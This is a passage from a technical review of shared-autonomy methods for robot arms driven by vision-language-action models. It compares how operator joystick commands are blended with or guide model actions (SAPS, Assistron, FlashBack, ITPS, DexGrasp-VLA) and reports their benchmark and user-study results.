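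In the classical example, the two cups are 30 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left of the centre line and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The operator wants the left cup, but the model is heading for the right one. The directions to the cups are only 37 degrees apart at the start, so an operator who steers straight at the left cup has a weight of less than 1%. The two commands do not form a right angle until the hand has covered roughly 25 of the 31.6 centimetres to the wrong cup. An operator who knows the rule would instead push directly left, rather than towards the cup, and get a weight of 87% at once.

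Rotation complicates all three rules. An operator who only pushes the hand sideways sends zeros for the three rotation numbers, and the formula treats those zeros as a command not to rotate. Equal blending then halves the speed at which the model turns the wrist, and takeover stops the turn. Under the cosine rule, a large rotation by the model also makes its command less similar to the operator's, even if both move the hand in the same direction.

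### Opposite commands and obstacles

Suppose the operator moves the hand left at 4 centimetres per second while the model commands the same speed in one of three directions.

| Model's direction | Takeover | Equal blending | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 cm/s left | 4 cm/s left | 4 cm/s left |
| Straight ahead | 4 cm/s left | 2 cm/s left and 2 ahead | 2 cm/s left and 2 ahead |
| Right | 4 cm/s left | No movement | 3.98 cm/s left |

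Equal blending fails when the operator's and model's commands are opposite, because they cancel out. In the two-cup example, the hand would move straight ahead to the point midway between the cups and stay there while the operator pushed left and the model pushed right. The operator could move it left only by pushing harder than the model. The cosine rule avoids this by giving the operator nearly all the weight.

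When the operator's command and the model's action are at a right angle, however, the cosine rule is the same as equal blending, and the hand moves diagonally. If a bottle is 10 centimetres ahead of the hand and 10 centimetres to its left, the operator's path to the left and the model's path straight ahead are both clear, but the diagonal path runs into the bottle.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, had already described this weakness: a weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Trautman attributed it to blending only after the robot has chosen its single best action without considering the operator's, when it can no longer choose another action that would suit both. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, found the same failure by using a search program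 to generate difficult scenes and operator inputs for a simulated arm. Blending caused collisions when the operator and the robot tried to pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

The problem is particularly awkward for a flow-matching model, because its training lets it choose one of several good routes instead of their average, and blending its choice with the operator's command can bring the average back. A separate safety layer could catch some of these cases. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes one for blended commands, with mathematical constraints that keep the arm from moving into a collision. SAPS does not estimate whether a movement is safe. Zhou and colleagues limited the operator's speed to about 20 centimetres per second in their tests, which makes a collision gentler but does not prevent it.

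### The gripper

Averaging makes little sense for the gripper. If the operator wants it closed and the model wants it open, a half-closed gripper may neither pick up the object nor let it go. SAPS therefore handles the gripper command, the seventh number in each action, separately:

$$a^{\text{gripper}} = \max\big(a^{\text{gripper}}_{\text{VLA}},\; a^{\text{gripper}}_{\text{operator}}\big).$$

A higher value means "closed", so either the operator or the model can start a grasp. The rule favours closing because dropping an object halfway is usually worse than holding it too long. But if the model grasps the wrong object, the operator cannot open the gripper while the model keeps commanding it to close, even under takeover. A switch that held the operator's latest choice would avoid this.

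### Tests with two practised operators

Only two people operated the robots in Zhou and colleagues' trials. One, who had never controlled a robot before, did the tests on LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and a real arm. The other, who had experience with robot arms, did the CALVIN tests. Each repeated the tasks many times, so the results show what a practised operator can achieve. They don't show how much operators vary, because each test had a single operator.

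LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many researchers use to compare VLAs. In one test, the robot had to put a packet of cream cheese in a basket, and the researchers moved the packet 8 to 29 centimetres from its usual position. When they moved it 15 centimetres or more, π0.5 alone succeeded in 22.9% of runs, and in several scenes it reached for the usual position. With equal blending or the cosine rule, success stayed at around 90%.

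An independent test shows the same weakness in the model. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) ran π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks, 200 times at each distance. It succeeded every time with the objects in their usual places, about 60% of the time when the target was 14 centimetres from its usual place, and 7% to 11% of the time at 28 centimetres, depending on the direction. It never succeeded at 35 centimetres, even in scenes where the target was still within reach.

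On the real arm, the operator could see the workspace directly. The researchers ran each method 20 times on each task, without takeover.

| Task | π0.5 alone | Teleoperation | Equal blending | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a marker off a plate | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 25% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a cabinet door | 5% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Teleoperation alone never failed here, so the mixtures helped by reducing the operator's work. The operator gave input during 49% to 69% of the control steps instead of all of them. The mixtures were also faster than teleoperation on the marker task, with no significant difference in speed on the other two.

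Zhou and colleagues think teleoperation kept up because the operator could judge depth, which is harder from a camera image. Most remote operators have only camera images, so they may gain more from the model's help than these trials show.

### LIBERO-PRO

Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of LIBERO runs, but the test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes, so a robot can do well by repeating a memorised movement. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the SAPS team, introduces a harder version to expose this memorisation. It changes the colour, texture or size of objects, moves them to new positions, rewords the instruction, sets a different task in the same scene, or changes the surroundings, such as the background.

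Moving the objects or changing the task brought most scores close to zero. The best result for moved objects was 38%, which π0.5 reached in one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks. In one scene, the robot was supposed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. The robot grasped a can of soup when the researchers put one in the bottle's place, and it grasped at the empty spot when they removed the bottle. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters.

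The scores for changed tasks are hard to interpret, however. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so programs that use this instruction give the model the old task but score it on the new one. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent test in which π0.5 received the correct instruction and succeeded in 26% of the changed tasks, compared with 1% on the official leaderboard. A model that follows instructions can therefore score as if it ignored them. Tests with moved objects do not have this problem, because the instruction is still correct.

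Zhou, Yang and their team chose ten LIBERO-PRO tasks with either swapped positions or a changed goal. In one, soup replaced the cream cheese that the robot had learned to put on a plate. In another, two mugs had changed places.

| Method | Success | Average time | Steps with operator input |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
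| Equal blending | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Cosine rule | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |

None of the mixtures succeeded more often than teleoperation, but all of them took less than a third as long. The operator had trouble judging depth on the screen and, when teleoperating, had to do every grasp slowly by hand. With SAPS, the operator often only had to push briefly towards the right object, and the model did the rest of the task.

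The differences between the three rules are less reliable. The operator used a gamepad for the cosine rule and a keyboard for the other two, so the device could explain some of the gap in success. It could also explain why the cosine rule needed input in almost three times as many steps, since people tend to hold a stick and tap a key. But the formula also gives a reason to expect more input. If the rule suppresses small corrections, the operator has to push for longer before the robot responds.

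Models that work alone have improved a great deal on LIBERO-PRO. Singh and Kanjilal trained a small model on LIBERO demonstrations with the objects moved to random positions, and gave it an explicit list of where the objects were. It scored 72% across all of LIBERO-PRO's changes to the tasks, and a larger version scored 73%, compared with 53% for π0.5. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained to reason in words before each movement. It completed 57.4% of the changed tasks, compared with 26% for π0.5 with correct instructions.

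*HarnessPAI* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) went further by having an AI agent write a program around the robot model. The program locates the objects, calls the model for the movements and checks the result, and the agent revises it after failures in practice scenes. The revised program succeeded in 96.5% of LIBERO-PRO runs without an operator. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the successful runs raised the model's own success rate from 34.9% to 73.7%.

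The 15% baseline therefore understates what a robot can now do alone on these tasks, at least when developers can prepare for them. An operator's push needs no practice scenes or new training, so it is still useful when something unexpected happens, which remains common. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested 17 robot policies under 42 kinds of change, including some that occur while the robot is moving. All 17 succeeded much less often. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.3% to 66.7% when the change was present from the start, and to 73.8% when it came during the task.

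### CALVIN and other ways to steer

In most of these tests, the model alone was so poor that almost any sensible correction would have helped. CALVIN shows what happens when the model is already good. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with a simulated robot arm at a desk that has a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a light switch and three coloured blocks. It has 34 tasks, and the robot receives five instructions in a row, such as opening the drawer and then pushing a block into it. The desk has four versions, which differ in their textures and in where the fixtures are placed. In the hardest setting, the model is trained on three versions and tested on the fourth.

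Zhou and colleagues used this setting for 30 chains of five tasks. They compared the cosine rule with two methods that steer a model while it generates an action. The first, ITPS, pulls each denoising step towards a position a person has marked. The second, DynaGuide, works without a person. It uses a separately trained network to predict the results of possible actions and pushes the model towards a desired outcome.

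| Method | Attempted tasks completed | Chains with all five completed | Steps with operator input |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 91.3% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 47.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Teleoperation, three times the time limit | 86.8% | 46.7% | 100% |
| ITPS | 89.4% | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| DynaGuide | 85.6% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Cosine rule | 94.9% | 76.7% | 13.7% |

The normal time limit was too short for a person working by hand, but even with three times as long, the operator did worse than the model. The cosine rule did better than either. It completed 23 of 30 chains (76.7%) and the model alone completed 19 (63.3%), a difference of only four chains.

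ITPS and DynaGuide made this model slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both methods were developed for weaker policies, which leave more errors to correct. When a policy is right more than 90% of the time, a steering signal that is always on will mostly disturb good movements. An operator can avoid this by intervening only when something goes wrong. This result does not rule out other ways of steering during generation. *Assistron* (2026) describes one that uses a pretrained VLA.

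The researchers also tested the methods on the kind of weaker policy DynaGuide was designed for, running each of 11 single CALVIN tasks ten times. The policy alone succeeded in 45% of runs, ITPS in 66%, DynaGuide in 80% and the cosine rule in 93%. But with the cosine rule the operator was active in about 80% of the steps, which is close to plain teleoperation, while DynaGuide had no operator. The comparison with ITPS is fairer, because its operator was active in about 76% of the steps.

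### When the model is confidently wrong

Zhou and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. SAPS does not measure the model's confidence, whether the task is progressing or what the operator is trying to do, so it gives a model reaching for an empty spot the same weight as one reaching for the right object.

They argue that takeover and the cosine rule reduce the problem because the operator can overrule the model when the two disagree. This works while the operator is pushing the stick. When the operator lets go, α returns to 1, and a model that still has the wrong target will turn back towards it. The operator then has to hold the stick until the robot's hand is close enough to the right object for the model to switch targets, or finish the task manually. The operator can therefore give little input only if a short push is enough to change what the model does next. It often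 was in the LIBERO-PRO tests, where the operator was active in 11% to 30% of the steps. On the real arm, where π0.5 alone was also unreliable, the operator was active about half the time or more.

The cosine rule can also give the model a high weight when the model is wrong. Zhou and colleagues call the cosine a measure of confidence, but it only compares the operator's direction with the model's. If the model is heading for a wrong object that lies behind the right one, the two directions will match, and the model will have 99.8% of the weight as the hand reaches the point where it should stop. A flat camera image makes this worse, because the operator may not see the error in depth either.

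SAPS does not warn the operator when the model is about to fail, so an operator who gives input in only 11% of the steps still has to watch the other 89%, ready to intervene.

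## Assistron: letting the operator's command shape what the model generates

SAPS averages the operator's command with an action that the VLA has already generated. Other methods bring the command in earlier, while the model is still turning noise into an action, so the model produces one action that already takes the command into account. Assistron, which a team at KU Leuven in Belgium introduced in June 2026, does this with a pretrained VLA. The idea first appeared in small models trained for a single task.

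### Adding noise to the operator's command

A diffusion model, a close relative of a flow-matching model, normally starts from pure noise. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, start it from the operator's command instead, after adding some noise:

$$\tilde a = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;u + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\varepsilon .$$

Here u is the command, ε is random noise, and $\bar\alpha$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the system adds more noise. The model then removes the noise, and the robot executes the result.

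This works because noise hides small differences before large ones. Suppose an operator pushes left with an unsteady hand. A moderate amount of noise hides the wobble but not the direction of the push. When the model removes the noise, it replaces the lost detail with what it learned from demonstrations, and the robot moves steadily to the left. With much more noise, the direction is lost too, and the model chooses one itself.

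The designer sets how much the model changes the command with a number γ between 0 and 1. At 0 the command passes through unchanged, and at 1 it has no effect on the model's output. Yoneda and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between following the operator and conforming to the demonstrated behaviour. In one of their simulations, an unsteady artificial operator steered a point towards a goal on the left, helped by a model that had learned from demonstrations of reaching both a left and a right goal. The point reached its goal in two of ten attempts without help and in most attempts with a moderate γ. With γ close to 1 the paths were smooth, but about half ended at the wrong goal.

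The model doesn't need a list of goals, and unlike the reinforcement-learning method of Reddy and colleagues, it doesn't need a reward. It learns only from demonstrations, with the goals removed from the data. But the operator's goal has to be something the demonstrators did.

Seventeen people tried the method in a spacecraft-landing game. They landed in 1.8% of attempts without help and 32.4% with it, though they still crashed or flew off the screen in 61%. Another 14 people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts while watching a video feed. With help, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and the average length of an attempt fell from 209 control steps to 144. Skilled operators have less to gain. In a simulated block-pushing task, help lowered an artificial expert's success rate from 99% to 95%.

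Removing noise in many small steps takes time, and an assistant has to do it again for every command. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to remove the noise in one step. Their system also adds no noise to the operator's command, but treats it as an expert action that is already noisy. The designer sets the assumed noise level. In the landing game, with an artificial pilot that often repeated its last command, each correction took 0.9 milliseconds and 88% of landings succeeded, compared with 13.6 milliseconds and 76% for the older method. The older method still did better with a pilot whose commands pointed the right way but were too weak.

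The difference was larger in a simulated task that required pushing a charger into a socket with half a millimetre of clearance. The older method never succeeded, while FlashBack succeeded in 29% to 70% of attempts, depending on the artificial pilot. Ten people also used a version of FlashBack to insert pegs with a real arm, seeing the scene only through a side camera. Their success rate rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, and their average time fell from 28.4 to 24.1 seconds. Two operators recorded the 180 demonstrations for this task in an hour. That is little work for one task, but a household assistant would need new demonstrations for every job.

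### Voice, model and joystick

To avoid this, *Assistron* uses a VLA without further training. Training one from scratch takes an enormous amount of data, and fine-tuning risks turning a general model into a narrow one. Without further training, however, VLAs are unreliable. In RoboArena, a benchmark of real-world tests, π0.5 succeeded in only 47% of trials. *Assistron* reports that the model often went to the right object and then narrowly failed, closing the gripper beside a handle or letting go too early. It therefore leaves the large movements to the model and has the operator help at the moment of contact.

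The operator first says what the robot should do, such as "put the grape in the drawer". Speech-recognition software turns this into text, which becomes the instruction for π0.5. The arm then moves without further input until it is about to grasp or release something.

To detect that moment, a small image network uses the robot's wrist camera to estimate the probability that the gripper is about to interact with an object. Assistron calls the operator only if this probability exceeds 0.5 and the VLA's next actions would open or close the gripper. The second condition prevents a call every time the arm passes close to something, but it also means that Assistron won't call the operator if the robot hovers beside an object without closing its gripper. The operator can step in at any time by moving the joystick, but has to notice the problem first.

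To train the network, the team labelled every camera frame from the two seconds before a gripper movement as "contact". In a dataset of more than 12,000 frames from tabletop tasks, the network classified 81.2% of the test frames correctly. The gripper condition filters out some false alarms, so errors in single frames matter less than this figure suggests.

When Assistron calls the operator, a message appears on the screen and the joystick vibrates. The system suspends the VLA's gripper command, so the operator alone decides when to grasp or let go. This avoids a problem in SAPS, where a model holding the wrong object can keep the gripper closed. Once the operator finishes the grasp or release, the VLA continues. In one recorded run, the operator corrected the hand's position at a drawer handle and closed the gripper, and the model then pulled the drawer open. In another, the model carried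 a pen to a point above a cup, and the operator lowered it in and released it.

### The command as a measurement

While the operator is pushing the joystick, Assistron treats the command as a noisy measurement of the action the operator intends. A bathroom scale that is accurate to within a kilogram gives useful information about a person's weight without settling it, and anyone who knows roughly what the person weighed last week can combine the two. Here the VLA supplies the prior knowledge, which is the range of actions that make sense given the images and the instruction. Bayes' rule combines them:

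$$p(a \mid u) \;\propto\; p(u \mid a)\; p(a).$$

The prior p(a) is the VLA's distribution over action chunks. The likelihood p(u | a) is a bell curve centred on the intended action a, and its variance $\Sigma_u$ represents how imprecise the command is. The posterior p(a | u) is high for actions that are likely under the prior and also fit the command. To compare the command with a whole chunk, Assistron converts the joystick push into joint speeds and repeats them for every step of the chunk.

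A flow-matching model produces samples from p(a) but no convenient table of probabilities to multiply. Assistron therefore changes the direction in which each denoising step moves. Let $a^\tau$ be the partly denoised chunk, with τ running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, and let v be the direction from noise to action. At any point, the model's current estimate of the finished chunk is

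$$\hat a = a^\tau + (1-\tau)\,v .$$

In the earlier example, a joint speed moved from a noise value of −0.4 to a recorded 0.8, so v was 1.2. Halfway through, the value was 0.2, and the estimate was 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8.

Knowing the operator's command changes this estimate. Tweedie's formula, a standard result about Gaussian noise, gives the size of the change:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid a^\tau, u] = \mathbb{E}[a \mid a^\tau] + \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\nabla \log p(u \mid a^\tau).$$

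The gradient at the end points in the direction that would make the operator's command more probable. The model has 1 − τ of the way left to go, so dividing the change by 1 − τ gives the correction to its direction. Assistron then approximates the gradient by assuming that the finished action follows a bell curve around $\hat a$. The correction becomes

$$g = \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\,\big(r_\tau^2 I + \Sigma_u\big)^{-1}(u - \hat a), \qquad r_\tau^2 = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{(1-\tau)^2+\tau^2},$$

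and each step follows v + g instead of v.

The last factor, $u - \hat a$, is the gap between the command and the action the model is heading towards, so there is no correction when they agree. The middle factor divides this gap by the total uncertainty. Part of that is $r_\tau^2$, the uncertainty about how the model's action will turn out, which falls from 1 to 0 as the noise disappears. The identity matrix, $I$, applies the same $r_\tau^2$ to every number in the chunk. The rest is $\Sigma_u$, which a designer can make smaller to give the operator more authority. The fraction at the front is very large at the start and reaches 0 at the end. It has no finite value at τ = 0, so a program has to cap it.

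For an action that is a single number, the correction is the gap multiplied by these values:

| Progress of denoising, τ | Precise command (variance 0.01) | Imprecise command (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

An imprecise command strongly influences the start of generation, when the broad direction of the movement is still undecided, but has almost no effect on the final details. A precise command continues to influence generation until the end, so the finished action has to stay close to it.

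### Left or right of a bottle

Suppose a bottle stands in front of the robot's hand, and the model passes it on the left or the right with equal probability. It moves sideways at about 4 centimetres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hand hits the bottle if it moves sideways at less than 2. The operator pushes to the left. Assistron treats the push as a measurement with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres per second. (All of these numbers are invented.)

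With a plain average, as in SAPS's equal blending, the hand hits the bottle whenever the model has chosen the right.

The posterior first changes the probabilities of the two routes. A push of 1 centimetre per second differs from the left route by 3 and from the right route by 5. The combined variance is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, so the left route becomes more probable by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{5^2-3^2}{2\times 4.25}\right) \approx 6.6,$$

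which raises its probability from 50% to 87%. Within each route, the command also shifts the speed a little, to 3.8 on the left or 3.7 on the right. Both still clear the bottle.

| Operator's push to the left | Plain average, if the model chose left | Plain average, if the model chose right | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm/s | 2.5 left | 1.5 right, collision | 87% left at 3.8, 13% right at 3.7 |
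| 2 cm/s | 3 left | 1 right, collision | 98% left at 3.9, 2% right at 3.6 |
| 4 cm/s | 4 left | No sideways movement, collision | 99.9% left at 4 |

A light push can therefore change the hand's route without pulling it into the space between the two. But this protection depends on the variance the designer chooses for the command. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same push of 1 centimetre per second would move the hand left at 1.1 centimetres per second and cause a collision. The protection also gets in the way when the operator wants to touch the bottle. A push straight ahead leaves both routes equally likely, so the hand goes around the bottle unless a new spoken instruction changes which actions the model is likely to generate. Assistron acknowledges that its method assumes the operator's corrections are actions the model might have produced itself, and suggests switching to plain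 teleoperation when they are not.

The table shows the exact posterior, which Assistron only approximates. Its bell-curve assumption is least accurate early in the process, when both routes are still possible and the true distribution has two peaks. To save time, Assistron also skips calculating how small changes to the noisy chunk would alter the model's estimate. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the method still picks sensible routes.

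### Why noising the command failed

A simpler approach would have been to add noise to the operator's command, as Yoneda and colleagues did. The Assistron team tried this with their VLA, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations from many places, but the arm moved erratically.

The team attributes this to the model generating more numbers than the robot uses. For each step of a chunk, the model denoises 32 numbers together, then sends 8 to the robot and discards the other 24. The operator's command supplies only the 8. Filling in the other 24 with random noise gives the model a mixture unlike those it learned to denoise. Because all 32 numbers influence each other during denoising, errors in the 24 also corrupt the 8 that move the arm. Assistron avoids this by starting with random noise for all 32 and correcting it as the model denoises.

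In a task with a drawer, Assistron's guidance reduced a typical measure of the arm's acceleration from 12.3 to 3.0 radians per second squared, and the jump in speed between consecutive chunks from 1.04 to 0.36 radians per second.

Noising does work with π0.5 in other conditions. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person draw a path on the camera image, mark a point or give a rough direction. A small VLA turns this into a draft action chunk, and the main policy refines the draft by adding noise and removing it. The system adds more noise with each new chunk, so the person's instruction fades and the policy gradually takes over. With π0.5, the robot moved as instructed after 99% of interventions. With two or three interventions per run, average task progress rose from 59.6% to between 72% and 90%, depending on the target.

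Zou and colleagues had trained their π0.5 on demonstrations of these tasks performed on their own robot, and the draft they gave it was a complete movement instead of a raw joystick command. They also found that even a few denoising steps could change a draft abruptly, and developed a gentler way of adding noise. The failure in the Assistron test therefore seems to come from how that model represents actions and how the team filled in the missing values, so it does not rule out noising for VLAs in general.

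### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

Guidance is of little use if the operator's command takes effect only after the current chunk ends. The original software for π0.5 took about 150 milliseconds to produce a chunk on the team's graphics card. A faster implementation reduced this to about 60, but with pauses for computation, the system could still update the movement only 8 times a second.

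Assistron avoids the pauses with real-time chunking, a technique from Black, Galliker and Levine's *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). The robot keeps executing the old chunk while the model computes the next one. If this takes 120 milliseconds and the robot performs an action every 20 milliseconds, it will perform six more actions before the new chunk is ready. Switching chunks at that point can cause a jolt. The old chunk may have been taking the arm over an obstacle while the new one goes underneath, and averaging the two would send the arm into the obstacle, as with the bottle.

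The method therefore fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to those that the robot is about to perform, and the model fills in the rest to match, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The later actions of the old chunk also influence the new one, but less and less, so the model can still react to new images. The correction at each denoising step has the same form as Assistron's, with the old chunk in place of the operator's command. Black and colleagues cap the correction's strength because the process became unstable without a cap.

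The technique was tested with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Adding up to 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's progress, whereas a robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay increased. With averaged chunks, the same delays made the arms shake enough to trigger the safety stop.

Assistron adds the operator's command to this scheme. It builds a reference chunk that begins with the actions already on their way to the robot and continues with the latest joystick command. It then guides the new chunk towards this reference and discards the part the robot has already executed. The movement stays continuous, and the operator's command affects all actions not yet fixed. The update rate rose from 8 to 15 per second.

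### Less effort, but no gain in speed or success

Seventeen beginners, none with a motor impairment, used Assistron to tidy a table. They saw a picture of how it should look and had to make five changes, each worth 20% of the score: open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a marker pen and a tube of toothpaste in two different cups. Nobody told them which instructions to give the robot. They had seven minutes. They also tried the task with the joystick alone and with the VLA alone, which they could direct only by voice.

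| | VLA alone | Assistron | Joystick alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 13.7% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Average time | Ran out of time | 324.5 s | 305.9 s |

On average, the VLA alone completed less than one of the five steps. Operators completed far more, both with Assistron and with a joystick and no VLA. Compared with the joystick, Assistron reduced the operators' effort, but they completed slightly less of the task and took 6% longer.

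Operators were active for 56.5% of the time with Assistron, using the joystick for 41.7% and speaking for 14.8%. That is about 183 seconds per run, compared with 306 seconds for steering with the joystick alone throughout. The team describes this as halving the active control time, but the reduction is about 40% if speech is counted and 56% if only joystick use is.

On NASA-TLX, participants reported significantly less mental and physical demand with Assistron than with the joystick. In another questionnaire, they rated Assistron easier to use and were more willing to use it again, but trusted it less. They also rated it as quicker, although on average it was not. Slower joystick users tended to gain more time from it. The VLA alone required the least physical effort but caused the most frustration.

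The VLA moves cautiously over long distances, which explains most of the lost time. It also sometimes misjudged the state of the task. In one run, it picked up the pen but began to let go when the red cup was outside the wrist camera's view. Assistron called the operator, who steered the pen to the cup. In the same run, the robot opened the drawer and then stayed beside it instead of fetching the grape. The operator had to pull the arm back before the model moved toward the grape. Small corrections at the moment of contact cannot reliably fix such errors, which the team lists as a limitation.

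A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the blending method. Participants opened the drawer and put the grape in it under three conditions: the joystick alone, a linear blend of the two commands, and Assistron's guidance. The VLA helped only while they were pushing the joystick. Guidance led to significantly shorter paths than either alternative and was significantly faster than the joystick alone, but the team reports no such time advantage over the linear blend. The model could not slow the task down by moving cautiously on its own, which may be why guidance saved time here but not in the main study. The team did not compare guidance with a rule like the one in SAPS, which gives the operator more weight when the two commands conflict.

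### Two other ways to steer generation

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ITPS, one of the methods that slightly worsened π0.5 in the CALVIN tests. A person clicks on a target, sketches a path or pushes the arm by hand, and the policy favours actions that fit this input. The researchers warn that adding a pull towards the input at every denoising step produces something close to the sum of two distributions, the policy's and the one implied by the input, which can include actions that suit the person but would fail. They repeat the denoising several times at each noise level to get closer to the product, which is what Bayes' rule requires. Assistron uses a single correction per step, which is faster but relies more on its approximations. In a toy kitchen, people used ITPS to redirect a robot that had already begun a task.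 With clicks and repeated denoising, the robot switched to the intended task in 71% of cases, compared with 38% by chance, but it completed whatever task it was doing in only 73%, down from 90%. It both switched and succeeded in 55%, up from 34%. Pushing the arm by hand changed the task in 89% of cases, but the robot then usually failed, and it both switched and succeeded in only 30% of attempts.

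*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rough action, such as "move left", and runs the flow-matching model backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. Running the model forwards from that noise gives a similar but more skilful action. Unlike random noise, the recovered noise keeps the information in the original command. The improvement depends on small errors from using only ten steps, because perfect reversal would return the rough action unchanged. The method also has no equivalent of Assistron's variance for setting the operator's authority. In simulation, with a VLM choosing the directions, it raised success by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of 42 tasks that the VLA almost never completed, while adding random noise did so on only 4. On a real robot with π0.5, people gave one direction per chunk,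 and the researchers used ten successful runs per task to train a small network that chooses the starting noise by itself. Training took less than a minute, and success without a person rose by an average of 60 percentage points across six tasks. A few corrected runs can therefore make later help unnecessary, whereas an Assistron operator has to correct the same mistake every time it occurs.

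## Two assistants for fine manipulation: ByteDance's hand model and the Residual Copilot

Two other systems reverse Assistron's division of work. The operator makes the large movements, and a trained model does the part that needs precision. In a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, the model closes a five-fingered hand around an object. In the Residual Copilot, from Columbia University and the University of Pennsylvania, the model fits together parts with less than a millimetre of clearance.

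### The operator moves the arm, the model moves the fingers

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the ByteDance system in *End-to-End Dexterous Arm-Hand VLA Policies via Shared Autonomy*. Its arm has six joints and its hand has twelve. An operator who controls all 18 directly has to steer the arm and shape the grasp at the same time. In the team's experience, about 30 minutes of this was a reasonable limit, and untrained operators found even 20 minutes tiring.

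The operator only moves a virtual-reality controller, while a VLA called DexGrasp-VLA sends commands to the robot's fingers 30 times a second. When the operator holds down a button, the robot's wrist copies every change in the controller's position and angle. When they release it, they can bring their arm back to a comfortable position without moving the robot.

The operator and the model control different joints, so their commands cannot cancel out as they can in SAPS. The model also does not have to infer which object the operator wants, because the operator brings the hand to it. But the model controls when the fingers close, so the operator influences the grasp mainly by positioning the hand.

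### How the hand learned to grasp

The team began with a small network that had no camera input. Its training data included 150 recordings of people controlling the robot hand through a hand-tracking sensor, and 68 grasps produced by a simple rule. The rule sets the next target position of a finger joint to

$$q_c = q_m + q_0\,e^{-k f},$$

where $q_m$ is the joint's measured position, $q_0$ its initial position, f the force on the fingertip and k a constant. Without contact, f is 0 and the target is a full step of $q_0$ ahead, so the finger closes quickly. When kf reaches 1, the step shrinks to 37% of its full size, and when kf reaches 3, to 5%. The target stays slightly ahead of the finger, which therefore keeps pressing, but the gap narrows as the force rises and the grip settles. The trained network could hold a paper cup, a soft-boiled egg and a 1.2-kilogram robot hand.

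To add vision, a person carried the robot hand by a handle through cluttered scenes and triggered the small network whenever the hand was near an object. This produced 180 successful grasps in scenes with 60 different objects. The team fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on these grasps to produce DexGrasp-VLA.

DexGrasp-VLA also uses touch. Each fingertip has 120 sensors that measure force in three directions, which makes 360 numbers per finger. The system reduces these to three numbers for the net force and 128 that summarize the pressure pattern. The net force helps the model regulate how hard it grips, and the pattern helps it detect an object slipping under the fingertip.

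In one test, the hand had to grasp an object, hold it for three seconds, then hold it for ten more with the camera covered. It made ten attempts with each of ten objects. It succeeded in 21% of attempts without touch input, 70% with the net forces, and 90% with both the net forces and the pressure patterns. In another test, a person carried the hand over piles of objects, some new to the model, and the hand succeeded in 95.5% of grasps.

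### Training one model for the whole robot

An operator working with DexGrasp-VLA then recorded 100 demonstrations with 20 household objects. Each recording pairs camera images and joint positions with the operator's arm commands and the hand model's finger commands. The team fine-tuned π0 on these recordings to control the arm and the fingers together, without an operator. They also added small networks that process information for the arm and the hand separately. In a test with ten objects, these networks raised the success rate from 88% to 95%, and from 19% to 58% when one camera was blocked.

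The whole-robot model still failed with some object orientations and in unfamiliar places. When it failed, an operator took over through the same interface and finished the job. The team recorded 50 corrections for difficult orientations and 50 for other failures. After each batch, they retrained the model from π0 on the enlarged dataset. The final model picked up an object and put it in a basket in 91.7% of attempts with the 20 familiar objects and 85.6% with more than 30 new ones.

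The hand model made collection modestly faster. One operator collected 110 recordings an hour with it and 90 with full manual control, a gain of 22%. For corrections, the rates were 100 and 80 an hour, a gain of 25%. At these rates, the original 100 recordings took about 55 minutes instead of 67. Saving 12 minutes does not make up for the work of collecting the 398 recordings and grasps used to train the hand model, so the model has to be useful for many later datasets.

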